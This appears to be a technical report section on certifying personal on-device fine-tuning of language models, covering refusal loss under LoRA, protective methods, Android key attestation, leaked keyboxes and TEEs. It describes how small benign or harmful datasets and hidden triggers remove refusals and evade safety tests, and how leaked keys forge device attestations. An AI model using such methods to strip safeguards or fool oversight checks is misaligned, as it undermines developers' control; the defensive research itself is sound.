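In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model for each user to score answers by how much that user would like them. Performance on safety and reasoning benchmarks fell by up to 20% for models trained on two synthetic datasets, but stayed roughly stable for those trained on a third, which records five real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The five mostly agreed with one another, so there was little personal taste to learn. These models only score answers, so the experiment did not measure refusal rates.

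Personal information can also weaken refusals without training. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), more attacks succeeded against assistants that drew on harmless memories about a user, in most categories of harm, and detailed memories had a larger effect than abstract ones. If a phone adds the owner's records to prompts, a refusal test should therefore include them too.

None of these experiments measured refusals after training an adapter on someone's real messages. The role-play study comes closest, but its fictional villains are more extreme than most phone owners, and its models date from 2024.

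### Three kinds of protection compared

Zhao and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters for ten of the characters with several protective methods. The first number in each cell below is the share of harmful requests refused, averaged over three test sets. The second is a role-play score for how closely the model's replies match reference answers, used here as a rough measure of personalization.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
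|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 95.1% / 21.5 | 94.3% / 18.8 | 98.1% / 19.9 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 83.3% / 27.6 | 83.0% / 26.6 | 85.7% / 29.4 |
| Data filter (SEAL) | 93.8% / 24.2 | 91.1% / 25.1 | 97.3% / 26.3 |
| Added safety examples (SafeInstr) | 86.6% / 27.4 | 80.9% / 26.4 | 84.9% / 29.5 |
| Projected update (SafeLoRA) | 84.9% / 26.7 | 85.1% / 26.4 | 89.0% / 29.5 |
| Penalty for drifting from the original (SaRFT) | 93.6% / 26.4 | 92.9% / 25.5 | 97.0% / 28.0 |

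SaRFT is the authors' own method.

### Filtering the data

The simplest filter scores each record for harmful content and removes those above a threshold. Suppose an owner has 2,000 examples, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of the harmful ones, leaving five. If it also wrongly removes 2% of the 1,900 harmless examples, the owner loses 38 of them and keeps 1,862. The harmful share of the training set falls from 5% to 0.27%.

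This filter would probably make a large difference. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that when 5% of the training data was explicitly harmful, models with ordinary LoRA adapters refused only 4% to 6% of harmful requests. The effect of the remaining five examples is less clear. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it only on ten harmful examples. Five mixed with 1,862 harmless ones may have much less effect, but only an experiment with that mixture could show whether they do.

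The filter is also unlikely to catch every harmful example. If it misses each one independently with a probability of 5%, the chance that it catches all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To have a 95% chance of catching them all, it would need to detect 99.95% of harmful examples.

Real filters may catch far fewer than 95% of harmful examples. Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on the answers in 100 openly harmful examples. OpenAI's tool flagged 21%, Perspective 17% and Detoxify 27%. GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the worst grade, so better filtering was possible in 2023, but with a model far too large for a phone.

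Even a perfect detector of harmful content would miss some of the data that weakens refusals. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no toxic content, which neither the moderation tools nor GPT-4 flagged. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on them, its answers to 87.3% of harmful requests received the worst grade. Data that wasn't designed to weaken refusals can also do so, as the results for Alpaca show. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety.

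Some newer filters therefore try to predict an example's effect on the model. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranks examples by comparing the model's internal representation of each one with its representations of safe refusals and unsafe answers. *DataShield* measures how far an example would push the model towards compliance. SEAL, the filter in the table, learns its ranking using a separate set of safety data.

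SEAL kept refusal rates within 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points of the original models' rates, but lost between 20% and 56% of the role-play improvement. It may have preserved refusals partly because the adapters learned less. When Zhao and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights instead of an adapter, SEAL did not lower the role-play score but hardly protected refusals, with a refusal rate of 73.8% compared with 73.0% for ordinary training.

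A ranking also needs a cut-off. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps a fixed proportion of the highest-ranked examples. On a phone, a rule that kept the top 80% would exclude 80 of 400 messages from training even if all of them were harmless. A fixed minimum score would avoid this, but might leave almost nothing to train on for someone whose messages are unusual.

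### Mixing in safety examples

The approved program can also mix harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, into the owner's data. *GR-SAP* (2026) uses synthetic safety examples for this. In its experiments, making them 10% of the training examples was enough to retain the model's safety training. An owner with 400 messages would need about 44 safety examples, which would add roughly 11% to the training time if they were of similar length.

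Qi and colleagues tested whether adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data preserves refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model gave answers with the worst grade to 91.8% of harmful requests. Adding 50 safety examples reduced this rate to 26.4%, and adding 100 reduced it to 23.0%. After training on the Alpaca dataset, the rate was 31.8% without safety examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. All of these rates are well above the original model's.

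Experiments with newer models also show that adding more safety examples doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into maths training for 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. A small number from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced harmful answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again. With examples from another dataset, BeaverTails, safety got worse as their share grew, possibly because the examples were noisy. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, added safety examples helped Llama but left Qwen and Gemma slightly worse than ordinary LoRA did. An instruction to "mix in 10% safety data" is therefore too vague to certify. The certificate should include a hash of the safety set used, and the developer should test that set with the specific base model.

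Role-play scores hardly changed, so personalization seems to suffer little. The owner may instead face over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), 8-billion-parameter models trained only on difficult harmful prompts refused 32% to 36% of plain harmless ones. Mixing in an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like attacks cut this to 14–17%, which would still annoy most people. It also raised the success rate of one set of attacks from 2.1–3.1% to 5.1–7.9%.

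*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats refusal loss as a form of forgetting and applies methods from research on models that learn several tasks in succession. DER, which replays earlier examples during new training, gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. It reduced refusal loss both when the new data was harmless and when it contained harmful examples.

### Constraining the update

A constraint limits how training may change the model, whatever the messages contain. One version projects the finished adapter onto directions associated with safety training. For each weight matrix, the developer subtracts the weights before safety training from the weights after it, and finds the main directions of the difference. *CSULoRA* (2026) does this for both the inputs and the outputs of the matrix. If P_R and P_L are the matrices that project onto those input and output directions, a strict projection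 replaces the adapter's update BA with

ΔW = P_L B A P_R

Everything outside the chosen directions disappears. The result is still a product of two thin matrices, P_L B and A P_R, so the adapter file stays the same size. The device doesn't need to send or receive any messages for this step, and the developer can calculate P_L and P_R in advance.

Suppose an update has a component of length 3 inside the chosen directions and one of length 4 at right angles to them. Its total length is 5, so the cosine similarity between the original and projected updates is 3/5 = 0.6. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a version that projects an update only if this similarity is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would leave the example unchanged, while 0.7 would remove the component of length 4, including anything it encoded about the owner. *CSULoRA*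 shrinks the component outside the chosen directions instead of deleting it.

In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, SafeLoRA's projection raised refusals by only 1.6 to 3.3 points over ordinary LoRA and kept at least 86% of the role-play improvement. A projection also doesn't control whether an update moves forwards or backwards along a permitted direction, so it can't rule out an update that reverses some of the safety training.

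*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) builds the protection into the adapter as a fixed module calculated from safety data. In the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training on harmless data with SaLoRA raised refusals of harmful requests from 82% to 99%, compared with 95% for ordinary LoRA. When 5% of the training data was harmful, models trained with SaLoRA refused only 12% to 16% of harmful requests, compared with 4% to 6% for ordinary LoRA. No developer would accept that rate, so an approved procedure would also need to filter the training data before using SaLoRA.

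SaRFT acts during training. It first picks out the examples most likely to weaken refusals, then adds a penalty if the model's predictions on them drift from those of the original:

loss = task loss + λ × Σ p log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives to a possible next word, p₀ is the original model's probability for the same word, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two models agree. If the original splits its probability 90% to 10% between two words, a shift to 85% and 15% gives a divergence of 0.012, and a shift to 50% and 50% gives 0.51. The penalty therefore discourages large changes much more than small changes of style.

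SaRFT kept refusals within 1.1 to 1.5 points of the original models and retained 80% to 86% of the role-play improvement, the best combination in the table. It flagged 20% to 41% of the training data, depending on the character. SaRFT still trains on these examples, which a filter would have deleted.

The choice of examples may matter less than the penalty. In an experiment that trained all of Llama's weights, Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to randomly chosen examples, and refusals rose from 73.0% to 82.9%. With the examples SaRFT selected, refusals reached 87.1%. Random examples thus gave about 70% of the benefit, though role-play scores were somewhat lower.

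The main obstacle to certifying SaRFT is that Zhao and colleagues chose λ separately for each character. For Llama adapters, they used 1.00 for Freddy Krueger and 0.25 for Stephen Hawking. A developer who can't see an owner's data can't adjust λ by hand, so the approved program would have to choose it by a fixed rule. The developer would then have to test that rule as well as the penalty.

### Averages and individual adapters

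A better average is valuable to a developer with many users. If a million owners each sent one harmful request to an assistant based on Llama-3-8B, then at the rates in the table about 167,000 requests would get past its refusals after ordinary LoRA training and about 65,000 after SaRFT, compared with 49,000 for the original model. This estimate assumes that the owners resemble ten fictional characters, but even a much smaller improvement could justify requiring the procedure.

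The average is a poor guide to any one owner's adapter. Ten adapters with an average refusal rate of 93.6% could all be close to that figure, or nine could refuse 98% of harmful requests and the tenth only 54%. The spread between Queen Catherine and Freddy Krueger after ordinary training is a reason to expect some poor results. *Two to Tango* (2026), which proposes another protective method, also warns that better benchmark results do not guarantee safe deployment. The average is an even poorer guide when an owner deliberately chooses data to weaken refusals.

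Certifying the result means checking the adapter itself, for example with a refusal test inside the TEE. This gives evidence about one owner's model, though tests can miss unsafe behavior too. Qi and colleagues trained a model with a hidden trigger. Its answers received the worst grade on 4.2% of harmful requests in an ordinary test and on 63.3% when the trigger was present.

A quicker check is to examine the adapter's weights. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trains a classifier to separate harmful LoRA updates from harmless ones in federated learning. The classifier needs every adapter to start from the same random values. This is difficult to arrange across independent participants, but an approved program can easily fix the values. The classifier also transfers poorly between base models, so each new model would need a new one. An owner with a copy of the classifier could search for a harmful adapter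 that it accepts.

### Evidence for certifying the procedure alone

To rely on the procedure without checking each resulting model, a developer would first need to run a trial on real personal data. The developer would fix the base model, filter, safety examples and settings in advance, train one adapter for each volunteer, and count the adapters that fell below a stated refusal rate. That count matters more than the average refusal rate. If none of n randomly chosen volunteers has a failing adapter, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

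The dataset that *PRISM-X* (2026) uses contains the stated preferences and rated conversations of 1,500 people in 75 countries. If an adapter were trained on each person's data and all 1,500 passed, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.2%, or 2,000 adapters among a million users. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 volunteers with no failures. The conversations are also a poor match for years of private messages, because they average only 3.4 turns and people held them for a study. Volunteers could keep their messages on their own phones and send back only test scores.

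The trial would need to include repeated updates, since an adapter that passes in January may fail after a year of monthly training. It should also measure usefulness, because a model that refuses everything or produces nonsense would otherwise look safe. Qi and colleagues found that harmful answers stopped increasing in some of their longer training runs, and suspected that the model had become worse at answering. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing protective methods, calls for both a low rate of harmful answers and normal accuracy on the user's task.

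A successful trial like this would justify certifying the procedure alone against accidental refusal loss, for people similar to the volunteers and for that version of the base model. To cover deliberate misuse, the developer would also have to pay skilled testers to try to defeat the procedure with data they choose, and the testers would have to fail. The ten unflagged examples from 2023 suggest that a content filter alone wouldn't pass this test, and SaLoRA's results with 5% harmful data suggest the same for a constraint without a filter. Until some combination of the two passes, a developer worried about deliberate misuse also has to test each adapter.

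## Android key attestation and its leaked signing keys

Whether a developer certifies the training procedure or tests each adapter, the result is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. Android phones show what happens to such keys when some owners want to defeat them. Android 7.0 introduced key attestation, and Google has required it since Android 8.0. Some apps use it to reject modified phones, so owners who have altered the operating system have a reason to make their phones pass as genuine.

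### What the phone signs

Android's version of attestation describes a key. During setup, a banking app can ask the phone to create a key pair in secure hardware, so that nobody can copy the private key and approve payments from another phone. The hardware signs a certificate for the public key, and the app sends it to the bank. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* lists what the certificate can contain, including:

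- a challenge from the bank's server, which serves as the nonce
- the security level, which shows whether the key is in ordinary software, the TEE or StrongBox, a separate security chip
- the boot state, which shows whether the phone started an intact operating system and whose key signed it
- the dates of the latest security patches
- the requesting app's name and version, with a hash of its developer's signing certificate

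The boot state comes from Verified Boot, which checks the signatures on the phone's software when the phone starts. The state is *Verified* if the operating system is signed with the manufacturer's key and *SelfSigned* if it is signed with a key the owner installed. *Unverified* means the bootloader is unlocked, so the phone will start any software. *Failed* means the software did not pass the check.

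The hardware can get the boot state from the bootloader without trusting Android, but it depends on Android for the app's identity. The Android Open Source Project describes the identity field as the "Android platform's belief" about which apps may use the key. The bank can therefore rely on this field only if the boot state shows an operating system the bank trusts. The field also contains no hash of the app's code, so two builds with the same name, version and signing certificate look identical.

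These values describe the phone at the moment it created the key. If the owner later exploits a bug to take over the running system, the certificate stays the same. The patch dates help a little, because they show which known bugs the phone may still have.

### Checking the chain

Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* sets out the checks:

1. The phone sends the certificate and the chain above it to a server. The phone can't do the checking itself, because compromised software could simply report a pass.
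2. The server confirms that each certificate signs the next, starting from a root certificate that Google publishes.
3. The server looks up every certificate in Google's revocation list.
4. It finds the certificate nearest the root that contains a description of a key, and ignores any later descriptions.
5. It compares the challenge, boot state, patch dates and app with the values it requires.

Step 4 prevents a simple forgery. An attacker could add another certificate to the end of a genuine chain, with a false description of a key that was never in secure hardware. A server that read the last description would accept the forged certificate.

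The revocation list is a public file that gives the status of each affected key and often a reason, such as a compromise or a software flaw. Older certificates contained the address of a conventional revocation list, but Google (2019) found that system too inflexible.

### Play Integrity

Developers who don't want to check certificate chains can use Play Integrity, a Google service that builds on key attestation. The app requests a token, and Google's servers evaluate evidence from the phone and return signed verdicts on the device, the app and the user's account. The developer's own server then decides what to do. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines three levels for the device:

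- *Basic* requires key attestation, but the bootloader may be unlocked.
- *Device* requires a locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's version of Android.
- *Strong* also requires security updates from the last year for all parts of the system.

Google (2024) announced these rules in December 2024, and they took effect in May 2025. Previously, according to Android Authority, app developers could choose whether to require hardware-backed evidence. Google estimated that the update rule would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%, which suggests that many certified phones go more than a year without a security update.

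### How much of a training certificate Android can supply

The training certificate described earlier has six entries. Android can sign one of them fully and part of another:

| Entry | What key attestation supplies |
|---|---|
| Nonce | The challenge |
| Training code | The app's name, version and developer, as reported by Android |
| Base model | Nothing, unless the weights are part of the operating system |
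| Filter | Nothing, unless it is part of the operating system |
| Data commitment | Nothing |
| Adapter | Nothing |

The exceptions arise because the certificate can include a hash of everything that Verified Boot protects. A manufacturer could put the base model and filter under that protection, but would then have to update the operating system whenever it changed the filter.

Android has no field for a completed computation. The training app could instead hash the six entries and sign the result with its attested key, or attach the hash to a Play Integrity request. The developer would then know that the approved app had submitted the hash from a phone that had started an intact copy of Android.

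This arrangement requires trusting far more software than a TEE certificate does, because the hardware attests only to Android, Android identifies the app, and the app reports what it trained. An owner who took over Android after startup could alter the training program in memory or give it a different adapter to hash. The certificate would still reveal failed updates and most modified operating systems. Google also provisions keys for virtual machines on Android, which could bring the measurement closer to the training program.

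### How factory keys leaked

An owner with a leaked attestation key can forge attestations without exploiting a bug in Android. For years, manufacturers installed attestation keys in the factory, and many phones shared each one. Sharing keys protected privacy, because an app could have used a unique key to recognise a particular phone.

A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains how some of these keys leaked. A keybox is the package of keys and certificates that a manufacturer loads into a phone. Many manufacturers encrypted it so that only one phone's hardware could open it. But development software often has a test mode that accepts unencrypted keys. If a manufacturer or supplier used an unencrypted keybox outside controlled testing, someone could extract it and use it on other devices. Google's certification rules forbid unencrypted keyboxes in production phones, but Google can't fully automate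 the check and relies partly on manufacturers' assurances and audits.

A modified phone with a leaked signing key can produce a certificate that falsely describes its bootloader as locked and its operating system as intact. Every signature is valid, so a verifier can detect the forgery only by checking the revocation list.

A-SIT Plus, which offers attestation software and services, considers leaked keys a poor tool for spreading malware, because criminals would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and phishing is cheaper. The keys are more useful to people who modify their own phones. This assessment is less reassuring for personal training, because the owner may be the attacker and needs only one phone to pass. A-SIT Plus also cautions against assuming that every factory-installed key can leak, since many older phones protect theirs well.

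### Revocation and its delay

Google looks for leaked keys in attestation data and on public sites, and researchers report others. Its policy is typically to revoke a key within several days of discovering the leak. It usually waits longer if it can first give the affected phones new keys securely, and it also considers how many phones a revocation would affect. For keys traded online, A-SIT Plus cites community reports of a delay of "days to a couple of weeks". Neither Google nor A-SIT Plus gives a total for the keys revoked so far, and a total wouldn't show how many phones were affected, because many phones share a key.

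Google measures its response time from when a leak is discovered, and the community reports concern keys already in wide use. A key that one owner uses privately might last much longer. Some sellers advertise keys that supposedly work for months or years, but A-SIT Plus advises scepticism and says many offers are scams.

A ten-day delay would matter more for a training certificate than for a banking app that checks the phone at every login, since the modified phone would lose access to the bank on the eleventh day. An owner who trains once a month needs a working key only once, and if the developer's approval lasts a month, the adapter could remain in use for weeks after Google revoked the key. The developer could store each certificate chain, check it against the revocation list every day, and cancel any approval that depended on a revoked key. Online services would then reject the adapter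 at once, but a loader that checks approvals offline would accept it until the approval expired.

Revocation also affects people who did nothing wrong. If 50,000 phones shared a key and one copy leaked, revoking the key would prevent all 50,000 owners from getting new adapters approved, but leaving it valid would let anyone with the leaked copy forge certificates.

Pinning can reduce the reliance on shared keys. The server records a key from the phone's secure hardware at first contact and requires it in later attestations. An attacker with a leaked key from another phone then can't impersonate the registered phone. But pinning assumes the first contact was honest, and an owner could use a leaked key from the start.

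### Keys issued to each phone

Google's main response was to stop installing private attestation keys in the factory. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes the replacement, remote key provisioning:

1. Each phone generates a permanent key pair in its secure hardware. The manufacturer sends the public key to Google, and the private key never leaves the phone.
2. When the phone first goes online, it generates attestation keys and asks Google to certify them. It signs the request with its permanent key.
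3. Google checks the request and returns certificates, which are generally valid for up to two months.
4. The phone uses a different attestation key for each app and requests more when the keys run out or the certificates expire.

A factory can no longer leak private keys, because it never handles them. Google can revoke one phone's key without affecting thousands of others, and it can withhold new certificates from phones with compromised software until they install a fix. Someone who extracted an attestation key from a phone's hardware could still forge certificates, but only until that key's certificate expired or Google revoked it. Someone who extracted the phone's permanent key could presumably request new certificates until Google noticed.

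The move to remote provisioning has taken years. Bires expected it to become mandatory with Android 13, but the Android Open Source Project now says Android 15 is the version that requires it. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only remote provisioning. Google introduced a new root certificate in February 2026, and phones with remote provisioning have used only that root since 10 April. According to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, phones with factory keys will keep the old root indefinitely, so a server must trust both roots to accept all genuine phones.

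A developer of personal models could accept only the new root, which would exclude leaked factory keys but also many older phones. A-SIT Plus considers it reasonable for services that need high assurance to require remote provisioning. Excluding older phones might matter less for personal training than for banking, because many of them would struggle to train a 3-billion-parameter model anyway.

The privacy protections in remote provisioning make it harder to count repeated attempts or remember a failed spot check. Google splits the work between servers so that it can't link attestation keys to a particular phone, and an app's developer sees keys that change regularly. Android does let preinstalled system apps request a temporary identifier:

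ID = HMAC( T, C, R; device secret )

HMAC is a hash that requires a secret key, T is the number of the current 30-day period, C identifies the app, and R changes if someone resets the phone during that period. A developer whose app came with the phone could use this identifier to count attempts within a period, but the same phone would look new in the next one. Some phones can also attest their serial number, which would make a permanent failure mark practical but could make every training certificate traceable to a particular phone.

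### Few apps use the checks

An attestation system also depends on developers using it properly. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) examined 125,421 Android apps downloaded in April 2025 and searched them for text specific to Google's Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet. The last column below covers only the apps that contained such text.

| Category | Apps | Neither service | SafetyNet only |
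|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million downloads | 69,312 | 86.7% | 30.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 75.8% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 90.5% | 77.3% |
| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 84.6% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 90.9% | 78.3% |

Google had shut down SafetyNet in January 2025, so the apps in the last column referred to a service that no longer existed. MacDonald and Herwig infer that the banking apps among them either didn't need SafetyNet for their main functions or were designed to keep working when the check failed. An adapter loader that kept working after a failed check would accept any adapter whenever the developer's server was unreachable.

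The low numbers partly reflect old and minor apps. The collection includes versions uploaded as early as 2017, and more than half of the government apps had not been updated in over two and a half years. Many apps also have no online service to protect. A text search can't show whether a server reads the verdicts, so the results are better evidence of how few developers adopt attestation than of how well it works for those who do.

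Many developers may not have chosen to include Play Integrity. Of the 7,323 apps that contained its code, a third had it only in components written by other companies, 5% had it only in the developer's own code, and the rest had it in both. These counts don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that most references are solely in other companies' components. Google's login service, Firebase Authentication, was the most common source. Such components often use attestation to protect their provider's servers and may do little for the app that contains them.

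Direct use of key attestation is even rarer. *KeyDroid* (2025) found 2,724 calls that request it, covering 0.98% of the keys that the surveyed apps created. An earlier study, which counted apps rather than keys, found key attestation in only five of 112,886 apps.

There is little evidence about how many determined owners these checks stop. According to MacDonald and Herwig, Google has suggested that apps with Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use, but the remaining 20% could include use by the most determined people. Of the 6,281 apps that called Play Integrity, 94.2% also contained another defence, such as a search for signs of a modified system.

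### Secure phones that fail

GrapheneOS is a security-focused version of Android for Google's Pixel phones. It runs with a locked bootloader, but because its own key signs the system, the boot state is *SelfSigned* and the phone can't get Play Integrity's device verdict. For phones with Android 13 or later, the rules produce these results:

| Phone | Boot state | Basic | Device | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
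| Certified, updated last month | Verified | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Certified, last updated two years ago | Verified | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| GrapheneOS, updated last month | SelfSigned | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Bootloader unlocked | Unverified | Pass | Fail | Fail |

An app that requires the device verdict therefore accepts the certified phone with two years of missing patches and rejects the up-to-date GrapheneOS phone. GrapheneOS says apps are enforcing Google's business interests, since the main difference between GrapheneOS and a certified system is that GrapheneOS doesn't license Google's apps. It also says that Play Integrity passes some low-quality phones whose hardware attestation doesn't work. Google replies that Play Integrity blocks nobody and that developers decide how to use the verdicts. That is true, but a developer who uses the default verdict is applying Google's definition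 of an acceptable phone.

GrapheneOS proposes that apps check key attestation directly. It publishes the fingerprints of its boot keys for 21 Pixel models, which a server can accept alongside manufacturers' keys. A-SIT Plus also describes a policy in which a server accepts the boot key of a trusted alternative system. GrapheneOS has an interest in this proposal, and the claim that it is more secure than the systems apps accept comes from GrapheneOS itself. But the proposal addresses the complaint without weakening the check, and it lets a developer require recent patches on all devices.

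A developer can safely accept a self-signed system, such as GrapheneOS, only if they trust its maintainer, so they should accept specific keys rather than every self-signed system. If an owner compiles a personal version of Android and signs it with a personal key, the boot state is also *SelfSigned*, but the system could identify any program as the approved training app.

### Who decides what a device may prove

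Other critics object to the power attestation gives companies, whether or not the excluded systems are secure. *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible as its old ...* (Doctorow, EFF, 2026) attacks reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification, an experimental feature that would let companies block people who run independent versions of Android, which many use to avoid trackers and advertising. *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a public comment on the specification for an EU age-verification app, urges the app's developers to abandon their plan to use Google's and Apple's checks. Exclusion is more serious there than in a game, because people can't easily switch to a different public authority.

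The civil-liberties argument is older than Play Integrity. A computer's owner can normally decide what it reports to others. For instance, if a website rejects one browser, the owner can make it identify itself as another. Attestation takes away that choice because the hardware signs a description that the owner can't change. A company that controls an important service can then dictate which software people run. One proposed remedy, an owner override, would let someone physically at the machine choose the description that the hardware signs. Remote malware couldn't use the override, so attestation would still protect owners from attackers.

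An owner override would leave a training certificate useful against accidents and malware but not against a dishonest owner. A developer who needs protection from owners therefore can't allow an override.

A narrower check could address part of the objection. The developer only needs to know how one program trained one adapter, not which browser or operating system the owner uses. If the hardware measured the training program in a TEE, a phone running GrapheneOS or even a heavily modified system could produce a valid certificate. Key attestation can't be this narrow because the operating system supplies the app's identity.

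The narrow check would cover only training, so the phone would still need a protected loader and protected memory for the running model. It would also need an attestation key, and a company that issues keys could refuse them to phones with unapproved software. The owner's freedom to choose the phone's software would depend on the issuer's policy and on how much the developer withheld from a phone without a certificate. Withholding a personal adapter would be a limited penalty, but withholding the whole assistant would pressure owners to accept whatever system the issuer approved.

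## Which consumer devices could run attested training

To certify a training program without evaluating the rest of the device, a developer needs a trusted execution environment (TEE) that can hold and measure the program. As of October 2026, no major family of consumer devices gives outside developers everything needed to do this. Android's protected virtual machines are best suited to it, but only preinstalled apps may use them. Windows PCs let outside developers run code in a protected environment, but don't give that code a protected GPU.

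The table covers whether devices have the environment, whether an outside developer may run code in it, whether that code gets enough memory and a fast processor, and whether the device can attest to the code.

| Environment | Which devices have it | Open to outside developers | Memory and fast processor | Attests to the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android: TrustZone | Nearly all phones | No | In research prototypes | No |
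| Android: protected virtual machine | Many recent phones, depending on the chip | No, preinstalled apps only | Memory yes, AI accelerator planned | Yes, where the phone supports it |
| Android: Arm CCA | Apparently none on sale | Yes, by design | Memory yes, accelerator uncertain | Yes, by design |
| Apple: Secure Enclave | All current iPhones and Macs | No | No | No, App Attest identifies only the app |
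| PC: Intel SGX | Older Core processors | Yes | Usually 128 MB, no GPU | Mostly ended in 2025 |
| PC: Windows enclave | Recent Windows 11 PCs | Yes, with a Microsoft certificate | Main memory, no GPU | Yes |
| PC: TPM | PCs that meet Windows 11's requirements | No | No | Only to software that the PC measures |

### TrustZone on Android phones

Android's rules make it almost certain that a phone has a TEE. The Android Open Source Project's compatibility rules for Android 17 require a phone with a secure lock screen to protect its keys in an isolated environment, though some phones that launched on much older versions are exempt. TrustZone is the usual way to do this. All four Pixel 11 phones run Trusty, Google's operating system for the TEE, according to Digital Trends' *Google's new Tensor G6 brings serious performance, efficiency, and security upgrades*.

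An outside app can use keys in this TEE but can't run its own program there. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) explains that vendors usually reserve TrustZone's protected side for their own services. An outside developer would therefore need an agreement with each phone maker.

With such an agreement, TrustZone could hold a language model. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in TrustZone on a 16 GB development board with a Rockchip processor. TrustZone can protect only eight contiguous blocks of physical memory, which devices normally reserve at startup. Reserving 8 GB permanently would leave too little for everything else, so TZ-LLM borrows memory from the operating system when a question arrives. It starts computing with the model's early layers while it loads and decrypts the later ones.

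Another problem was that the full driver for the board's neural processing unit (NPU), a chip component built for AI arithmetic, has about 60,000 lines, which is a lot of code to trust. Wang and colleagues left that driver outside the TEE and wrote a second one of about 1,000 lines that only starts the protected jobs. Across three benchmarks, TZ-LLM took 5% to 28% longer to produce the first word of an answer than an unprotected model that also loaded from storage. A simple TEE version without these improvements took four to eleven times as long as TZ-LLM. *FlexServe* (2026), which describes a later TrustZone system, reports producing the first word 2.4 times as fast as an optimised baseline.

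Both systems run a finished model, and there is much less evidence about training one. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on attacks on, and defences for, on-device models, but it excludes training. About half of the defences it found protect the model from theft, which is also TZ-LLM's purpose.

### Protected virtual machines

A newer option on Android is the protected virtual machine. It runs its own small operating system, and a hypervisor prevents Android from reading its memory, even if an attacker has taken over Android. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview* describes pKVM, Google's hypervisor. Chipmakers may supply their own, such as Qualcomm's Gunyah.

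This environment can attest to the training program itself, which Android's key attestation can't do. The Android Open Source Project's *VM Remote Attestation* describes a process with an intermediary:

1. The phone starts a small virtual machine whose only job is attestation. Google's server checks the record of how it booted against a key that the manufacturer registered.
2. The training program, in its own protected machine, requests attestation and supplies the developer's nonce.
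3. The intermediary compares the program's boot record with its own, to confirm that both machines run on the same trusted base.
4. The program receives a new private key that nobody else has, and a certificate for it.
5. The program trains the adapter, hashes the six entries of the training certificate and signs the result with that key.

The certificate from step 4 contains the nonce, a flag that shows whether every boot stage ran in its normal secure mode, and a list of the app packages and system modules in the machine. For each package or module, it gives a name, a security version, a hash of the code and a hash that identifies the signer. The developer can compare the code hash with its approved list to tell apart two builds with the same name.

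The check must still cover part of the phone's operating system. Because pKVM is built into the Android kernel, an owner who replaces the kernel also replaces the hypervisor. A developer could accept unusual apps and settings, but would have to approve the kernel. Gunyah is separate from Android's kernel, so Qualcomm phones might allow more freedom.

Google had an outside laboratory evaluate the hypervisor, pKVM. In *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software*, Google reports that pKVM reached the highest level of SESIP, a security certification for connected devices, after tests that assumed skilled and well-funded attackers. Google also says that many TEEs have only lower certifications or none, and that it will require manufacturers to use isolation of the same standard for various security operations.

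### Which phones have protected virtual machines

In November 2024, Google's device catalogue listed 361 phone and tablet models with the virtualization framework, none of them from Samsung, according to Android Authority's *Android 15's virtual machine mandate is aimed at improving security* (2024). Android Authority later reported that Samsung had disabled the framework on compatible phones until its One UI 8 software. Google now requires the framework on new chips that launch with Android 15 or later. By October 2025, most phones launching with Android 16 had it, according to Android Authority's *Qualcomm's new Snapdragon chip misses out on one of Android 16's best* (2025).

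These counts overstate how many phones could run attested training, which needs protected virtual machines. The Android Open Source Project's rules let the framework offer protected machines, ordinary ones whose memory Android can read, or both. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite and 8 Elite Gen 5, used in the Galaxy Z Fold 7 and the Xiaomi 17 Pro among others, offer only the protected kind. Reviewers have complained that Android's Linux Terminal app won't run on these phones because it needs an ordinary machine, but the lack of ordinary machines doesn't prevent attested training.

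Whether a phone could run attested training can also depend on where someone bought it. Android Authority's *Here's which Samsung Galaxy S26 phones support Android's Linux terminal* (2026) says the Galaxy S26 and S26 Plus have Snapdragon chips in the US and Samsung's own Exynos chips in most other markets. The Terminal works on the Exynos versions, which shows that they support ordinary virtual machines but not whether they support protected ones.

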